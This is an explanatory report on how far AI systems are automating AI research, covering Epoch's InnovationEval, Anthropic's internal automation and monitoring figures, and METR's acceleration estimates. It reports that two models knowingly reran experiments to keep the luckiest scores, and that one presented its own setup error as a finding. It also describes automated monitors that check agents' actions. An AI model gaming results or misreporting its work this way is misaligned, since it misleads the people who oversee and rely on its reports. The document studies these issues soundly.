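Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids some of these problems because it measures results numerically. It tests whether an AI can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to beat a strong existing method.

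GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. But the model's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also misled their readers by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind among the CRUX agents, possibly because those agents had no numerical target to inflate.

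Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still did worse than the original, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. This is compatible with the smooth engineering in the CRUX study, because making a new method work, unlike making an experiment run, takes patience and a sense of which failures to ignore. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, much as the CRUX agents abandoned their early ideas.

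InnovationEval has so far compared AI with a single successful technique. Many human attempts to improve on a strong method must fail too, but the failed attempts rarely become the benchmark. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's technology can do. Kirgis and colleagues report that they didn't use the model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

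### Epoch's own work

Epoch also tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In the October version, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the most important ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

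One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how a single bad judgment can spoil otherwise competent work. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, but the conclusion was wrong, and someone who read only the conclusion might not have noticed the error.

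Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to notice when a first attempt needed replacing.

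Models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed by 17 points on the test, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benchmarks miss much of the job. But the test covers a small research organization's tasks, and only some of them resemble work at an AI company. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, which would be useful to an employer but falls short of Epoch's standard for staff.

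### Why mathematics has gone faster

AI's results in mathematics show that difficulty alone doesn't explain these failures. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

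People had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so AI can do more than repeat known solutions. But the question was already fixed, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. Lean also gives unusually good feedback. It always rejects a faulty step, and does so with little computation, so a false proof can't pass by luck no matter how many attempts the AI makes.

InnovationEval also had a clear score, but its feedback was much worse. Each training run used expensive computing time and produced a score that varied by chance, so a useless change could look like progress. This may be why a checkable goal helped AI so much more in mathematics than in machine learning. Another reason may be that an AI company can spend far more on a famous problem than Epoch spent on its test.

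Progress in mathematics also doesn't carry over evenly to other technical work. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but remained behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

### Whether the gap is closing

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The tests show a wide gap, but there is little evidence that it is growing. CRUX has studied research ability over only a few months, and its scores aren't on the same scale as time horizons or mathematics benchmark scores. Researchers would have to measure performance on both kinds of task repeatedly, in comparable units, to show that the gap is growing.

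AI is getting better at open-ended work. In the CRUX study, Claude Opus 4.8 produced better papers when the team let it reason at length, although it made the same kinds of mistake either way. Owen and Bye judge that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. The best score on Epoch's staff-work test rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if Epoch graded both rounds the same way.

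The forecasters can point out that benchmarks have often looked hard until shortly before AI solved them. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Winning requires a long series of connected decisions, one of the things the CRUX agents failed at. But it is clear whether a player has won a game, and the best humans are still far ahead at the hardest setting.

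There is less sign of progress in learning from experience, which would help an agent recover from a failed line of research. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models improved when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Kirgis and colleagues add that several leading models failed to improve even after 30 games in which they could write down what they had learned. These results fit Narayanan's hypothesis that AI systems don't revise their understanding of a problem while working on it, but they leave open whether better training could change this.

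### Whether an intelligence explosion needs open-ended research

An AI company needs better models, not AI-written conference papers, so people could choose measurable targets, such as faster code or cheaper training, and have AI search for ways to reach them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on known measures.

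AI that could do only the measurable part of research might still cause a large burst of progress. But in the AI Futures Project's model, progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips unless research taste improves too. So if the model is right, lasting acceleration requires much of what the CRUX agents lacked, including the ability to design an informative experiment and recognize when an approach deserves another try.

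Some of that ability might be easier to train inside a company than at a conference. A company has records of thousands of past experiments, and it could train an AI to predict which ones worked. That would turn part of research taste into a task with a checkable answer. This training wouldn't cover questions nobody at the company has asked, or improvements whose value appears only years later.

Automated research could also be useful with a low success rate. If an agent had one good idea in a hundred attempts, a company could run a hundred copies, but it would then have to find the good result among 99 bad ones, some with misleading claims of success. Checking whether a piece of code runs faster might take minutes. But Kirgis and colleagues say that each shadow evaluation needed experts who could spend days on the review, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result in InnovationEval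 themselves.

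## Whether organizational friction slows AI use inside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company can start using a new model before the company announces it. AI Futures Project argues that AI companies also face little regulation, that their staff are unusually skilled at using AI, and that no particular obstacle stops them from adopting the latest models quickly. It concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside AI companies, which is the only place where its forecast depends on fast adoption.

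Part of the forecasters' case also applies outside AI companies. To use older predictive software, such as Epic's sepsis tool, a hospital's management had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists and train doctors. A general-purpose chatbot requires none of this. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and they think the doctors mostly did so without going through their hospitals.

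Individuals can adopt AI quickly while their organization barely changes. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same staff, rules and waiting lists. Similarly, every researcher at an AI company might use AI agents all day while the company allocated chips and approved projects as before. So universal adoption does not necessarily remove organizational friction, the delay that habits, unwritten knowledge, review, coordination and rules impose on the use of a new technology.

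### A company that is its own customer

The stages from invention to diffusion usually involve several organizations, such as an AI developer, a software firm and a hospital, each with its own budget and reasons to wait.

When Anthropic uses Claude to build the next Claude, its own staff train the model, build coding tools around it and use those tools in their research. If a tool fails, the researcher using it can tell a colleague who is able to fix it. The company also keeps the whole benefit of adopting the tool, so nobody has to persuade a sceptical buyer.

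AI companies' use of their own models should greatly shorten the feedback loop between innovation and diffusion, which took decades for electricity. But someone still has to connect a new model to the company's code and chips, decide what it may do without permission, and find out what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### The essay's obstacles in a laboratory

Safety rules are the least important obstacle to AI use inside a lab today. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because simple models are easier to check. No comparable body of rules governs an agent that edits training code.

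That depends on the law, though, which could change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. He would also let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. If legislators adopted this, AI companies would face some of the friction that hospitals face now.

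The risk of harmful errors slows adoption less in AI companies than in medicine or driving, but it still matters. Most failed experiments waste only computing time. An agent would do far more harm if it damaged a large training run, leaked the company's model, or reported a false result that other teams then built on.

Anthropic has responded with automated supervision. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company released, one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026, it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002%. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks. People review about 50 of those.

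Checks like these take very little time, so agents can work without waiting for a person to approve each step. But we can't tell from the low number of human reviews how many serious errors the software misses. If a company discovered that the software was missing many of them, it might slow down considerably.

Unwritten knowledge is still an obstacle inside AI companies, but a weaker one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. AI researchers also know a lot that they haven't written down, including why a team dropped an idea two years ago and which colleague's measurements to trust. But they work in code, experiment logs and chat messages, which an AI system can read. These records capture more of what people did than of why they did it, so agents might reconstruct the procedure but still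 lack the judgment behind it.

Sharing data within the company is hardly a problem, because the company owns these records. Sharing between companies is harder. When METR investigated research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. What one company's agents learn from its records may therefore stay within that company. This slows the industry more than it slows the leading company.

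People take time to change their habits everywhere, but there is direct evidence that they change faster inside an AI company. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared how people inside and outside OpenAI used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. By mid-2026, nearly everyone at the company used it, and it had largely replaced ChatGPT for their work. Adoption outside the company was growing fast but remained lower and more uneven.

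The comparison supports the forecasters, although the two groups differ in many ways besides friction. OpenAI's staff chose to work at an AI company, and the tool suits much of their work unusually well. Within the company, the monthly amount of text that AI produced for the median researcher rose more than fiftyfold between November 2025 and June 2026, while the amount for the median employee in a legal role rose thirteenfold. Both groups had the same employer and the same tools, so the kind of work evidently matters as well as the kind of organization. Neither figure measures how useful the text was.

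Reorganization is the obstacle most likely to last. Just as factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, an AI company may have to reorganize its research teams around agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. A researcher with thirty agents is doing a manager's job and may not do it well. The company also has to decide who is responsible for the agents' results and whether teams designed for ten people still make sense. It can try new arrangements within weeks because it doesn't have to alter a building, but it can't know in advance which ones will work.

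### Delays peculiar to AI research

AI companies also have bottlenecks that most organizations don't, such as the queue for computing power. If agents let researchers prepare ten times as many experiments and the supply of chips stays the same, nine out of ten will have to wait or be dropped. Choosing among them then takes more of everyone's attention.

The policy writer Dean Ball expects people to keep deciding which research directions get chips for some time. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he describes a researcher who spends months refining an idea for a new direction, recruiting colleagues and persuading management to provide chips. Agents can help refine the idea, but the other steps involve bureaucracy and internal politics, which he considers much harder to automate than coding. A company could let AI divide the budget for small experiments by predicted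 value, but rival teams would probably still fight over the budget for large ones.

Training runs also cause delays. Agents may benefit from a better training method only after the company has trained its next AI model, as in the forecasters' revised model, and large runs take a long time however quickly people or agents write the code.

Review becomes harder as the volume of code rises. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would spend the whole eight-hour day on it if everyone produced eight times as much and each line took as long to check. AI can do some of this work. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* summarizes the company's finding that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. But people were still doing the reviewing. Anthropic could end the wait for human review by letting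 Claude approve Claude's code, but it would lose a check that doesn't depend on Claude.

Security slows companies down in a similar way. An agent is most useful if it can read all of the company's code and use its best models, which is also the access a thief or saboteur would want. Dividing research into compartments protects it, but also keeps agents and people in one compartment from learning from work in the others.

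OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use because research has many potential bottlenecks.

None of these delays has yet proved an obvious barrier at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company, interviewed about 15 employees and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best outside evidence on friction in a lab, and it favours the forecasters. But it covers only one company and one year ahead, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

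### What the companies' records contain

Anthropic's records leave little doubt that its staff have adopted AI for coding. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%.

Claude went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Even that probably overstates the friction, because some of the delay came from waiting for better AI. The models of early 2025 were too weak to do most of the work.

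The volume of code is a poor measure of how much more the company gets done. In 2025, when people were predicting that AI would soon write 90% of code, an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that this would make engineers less than twice as productive. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A researcher may now ask for a chart that nobody would have bothered to program before, and its code counts as much as a repair to the training system.

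According to TokenFeed, Anthropic conceded that an eightfold increase in its code output almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. It also thought the fourfold gain its staff reported in a survey of 130 employees was somewhat too high. Even a fourfold gain would be remarkable. A later Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, says its author would then "radically shorten my timelines".

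Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research Claude leads, using a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026 for rating individual tasks. It published the result in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person does the task without AI |
| 1, marginal | AI occasionally helps to look something up, suggest ideas or polish text |
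| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

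According to IT之家, Anthropic applied the scale by first compiling about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted these into a hierarchy with 378 task types at its lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5.

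The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may make the underlying change look more sudden than it was, because it depends on a threshold. If many tasks had been just short of level 4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them up to it at once. It's still a large change in how a company works, and slow-moving habits didn't prevent it.

The ratings also depend on Claude judging Claude. Using a separate model as the judge guards against some errors, but two versions of the same system may miss the same ones. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on how closely a person directed the work.

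OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion, though it isn't on the same scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of creating an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were running several agents at once, and their use of agents was growing faster than other teams' use. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

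In both cases a company chose what to measure and what to publish about itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that the public learns about automated research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases like these. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations check its figures from inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

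### The software-engineering precedent

Narayanan accepts that AI companies use AI heavily, but he expects automating the tasks of AI research to have effects similar to those of automating coding. In many software teams, AI now writes nearly all of the code, yet the teams still employ engineers, and it is unclear how much better off the people who use their software are.

The engineers still do the work between tasks, which Narayanan thinks is too hard to specify. Besides writing code, programmers have always had to find out what a customer needs, settle disagreements with other teams, and notice when two pieces of code that are each correct will cause problems together. As the specified work takes less time, the rest takes up more of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor made a general version of this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicting that people would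 keep moving to tasks that AI had not yet automated.

For example, one agent in an AI lab might write a filter to remove bad training data, while a second trains a small model on what remains and a third tests the model. Each agent completes its task correctly, but the score rises only because the filter also removed the hardest questions from the test. Nobody assigned an agent to check for this because nobody knew it needed checking.

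Anthropic's description of its engineers' careers fits Narayanan's account. Beginners carry out tasks that others have specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on.

The scale behind the 26% figure could miss the work that connects tasks, because it rates only the tasks on a list. Epoch's list includes some decisions that require research taste, such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, but it can't include problems that nobody has noticed. A company could therefore reach level 4 on nearly every listed task and still depend heavily on its people.

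The precedent has weaknesses too. Engineers can keep their jobs even if AI speeds up their work enormously, since a company will employ anyone whose work is worth more than their salary. A company could still find its engineers useful even after the forecasters' Automated Coder arrived. Software teams have also only recently begun to rely on AI for nearly all of their code, and organizations often look inefficient while learning to use a new tool.

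The lack of clear gains for users is stronger evidence, but it may apply less to AI research. A firm that makes accounting software has to wait for customers to learn a new feature and decide whether they like it, while an AI company can test a new model on its own work the same week. The company can misjudge the result, as Epoch's experiments with AI-led research suggest, but it can try again without waiting for customers.

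The forecasters' best answer is that research can move fast even if it still needs people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one future Anthropic describes, people still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 people does the work of an organization of 100,000. By the bottleneck formula, a team that spent a fifth of its time on connecting work could still go five times faster if AI did the rest instantly.

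The fifth of the work that people still do could shrink. Lifland expects AI to learn to do the monitoring and checking that people now do themselves. Some of the work might also disappear without being automated. Human researchers write memos, hold meetings and hand over projects because they can't read each other's minds. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems with other ways of communicating might not need to write memos summarizing their findings.

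Some kinds of research need little of this work. Ball asks readers to imagine a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within current methods and 200 explore new ones. Agents could multiply the efforts of the 800 even if people kept supplying all the original ideas. He doubts this would make yearly efficiency gains ten times larger, but thinks it could double them or increase them by as little as a fifth. Ball is therefore closer to the forecasters on whether companies will automate their research than on how much they will gain from doing so.

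Narayanan could reply that more agents also create more connecting work. A thousand experiments produce more contradictory results than ten, and somebody has to work out which to believe. The agents in the CRUX study did this badly, drawing sweeping conclusions from a few small tests.

Neither side has measured how much time researchers spend on this work or whether the amount is shrinking. The next editions of Anthropic's index may help. Moving from level 4 to level 5 means giving up the supervision, correction and approval that Narayanan expects people to keep. If a large share of research reaches level 5 within a year or so and the results hold up, his precedent will have failed. If the share at level 4 rises towards 100% while level 5 stays near zero, he will have been right about who does the remaining work, though the research might still go much faster.

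### Delay on purpose

Companies can also create friction deliberately. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

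The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that postponing the training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can keep improving its methods and use them in the next model when training starts. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

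Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system, which is what Lifland is measuring.

Waiting periods would do more because they apply again with each new model. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both versions.

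| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A fixed wait leaves researchers further behind as research speeds up. If AI were improving ten times faster than usual, it would progress as much in 14 days as it normally does in 140, and researchers would be working with a model well behind the newest one. A company would also be most tempted to abandon the rule at that point.

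These estimates come from the forecasters' own model, which assumes that companies otherwise move as fast as they technically can. A 14-day rule would change nothing if ordinary friction already kept new models out of research for a month, just as it would make little difference to a hospital that takes years to adopt a new tool. But Anthropic evidently regards the rule as a real sacrifice, which suggests that its researchers would normally start using a new model within 14 days.

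Anthropic's waiting periods fit Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that people and institutions set the pace of AI. They are weaker support for the normal-technology thesis's prediction that organizational friction will slow AI use, since a company that has to impose a delay can't have had much of one already. The rule is also voluntary, so Anthropic's rivals can keep using their newest models immediately.

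Amodei's proposed law would bind them all, but regulators would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait generously assume the law covers every incremental improvement. If it covered only large improvements, a company could divide one into ten small updates and use each immediately.

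## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much AI contributed

A company can hand most of its coding to AI without getting better models any sooner, so finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring the models themselves over time. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and in November OpenAI released measurements of its own models going back to 2022. Both sets of measurements show a faster pace, but neither firmly establishes how much of the speedup AI caused.

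### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The investigators examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic also told them when most of its staff first had access to each model. Those dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

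METR took no payment for the report, although Salvaggio describes it as commissioned by Anthropic. It received only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's control over access is a more serious limit on METR's independence. The company could turn down requests, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized the company's redactions.

METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

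| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the main analysis, the new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier one of about 15.

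The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa reports that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of the test tasks is assumed to be distributed. Different assumptions give results from 1.1, which would mean the pace had hardly changed, to 2.9, and METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's judgment that the pace has roughly doubled therefore depends heavily on evidence beyond the published scores, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment.

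METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent speedup an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would distort a comparison that mixes models from different developers. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look fast.

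### A jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, but one unusually good model can look like a change in trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models. If so, the pace of progress might fall back once computing power returned to its usual trend. Anthropic may also optimize its models for its own internal benchmarks, according to the analysis, which would inflate their scores.

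METR's access to unreleased models helped most in judging whether progress had sped up or made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that case much harder to defend, because their scores continue the steeper trend. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the idea that Anthropic simply built bigger models faster.

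AI progress could have both jumped once and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. On that reading, the lasting speedup is real but smaller than METR's main estimate.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and adding 80% of that increase, about 0.7, to the old pace of 1 also gives 1.7.

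The evidence for the 80% figure is much weaker than the evidence for the 1.9 figure. Anthropic could have sped up because it bought more chips, hired more people, found better training data or used more AI. METR had records of several of these and could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute. Its division of the speedup among the other causes is a subjective estimate. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

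The interviews give mixed evidence on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of AI's contribution so far has therefore come from helping people with their research.

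Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution. METR ruled out training compute, the computing power that goes into the models themselves. Research compute is separate and runs the experiments that test new ideas. If AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

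The table applies both shares to METR's estimates of the pace. METR made its 80% guess about the current acceleration as a whole, so using it in the other rows is only illustrative.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. Chips are expensive and slow to obtain, so the company may not have been able to increase the two inputs together. If Anthropic moved chips into research because AI had become useful there, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. But the distinction still matters a lot for whether progress will keep accelerating, because a company can only move chips from serving customers to running experiments until it has none left to move.

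### What readers cannot check

Anthropic's redactions let METR publish its main conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. METR lists the kinds of material it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they help show, with less reliance on benchmarks, whether Anthropic's software is improving faster. The public version also omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

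Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), so it had another reason to care about its image.

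Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. But publication would let outsiders debate those interpretations. Without it, anyone who accepts the 80% figure is relying on METR's judgment.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it, taken from the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated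 research caused this, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

The company can meet this threshold while people still do much of the research. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

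In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its best tests no longer registered improvements in its models. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure still in the private version of the same risk report, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

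METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

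Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with a 19-month average that may include a slow stretch. A faster baseline would make the multiple smaller. If AI alone has to account for the whole doubling, a figure of 1.7 falls short. The precise number matters less than who gets to see it, because nothing dangerous happens at exactly 2. Readers of the public August report waited almost three months to learn that one of Anthropic's own indicators stood at 1.97.

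### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The second record comes from a different company and uses a different kind of measurement. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. To score these predictions, developers give the model the beginning of a text and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The average over many tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction.

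Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants AI companies to adopt it as a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct next token, calculated from the values in his post as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

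| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
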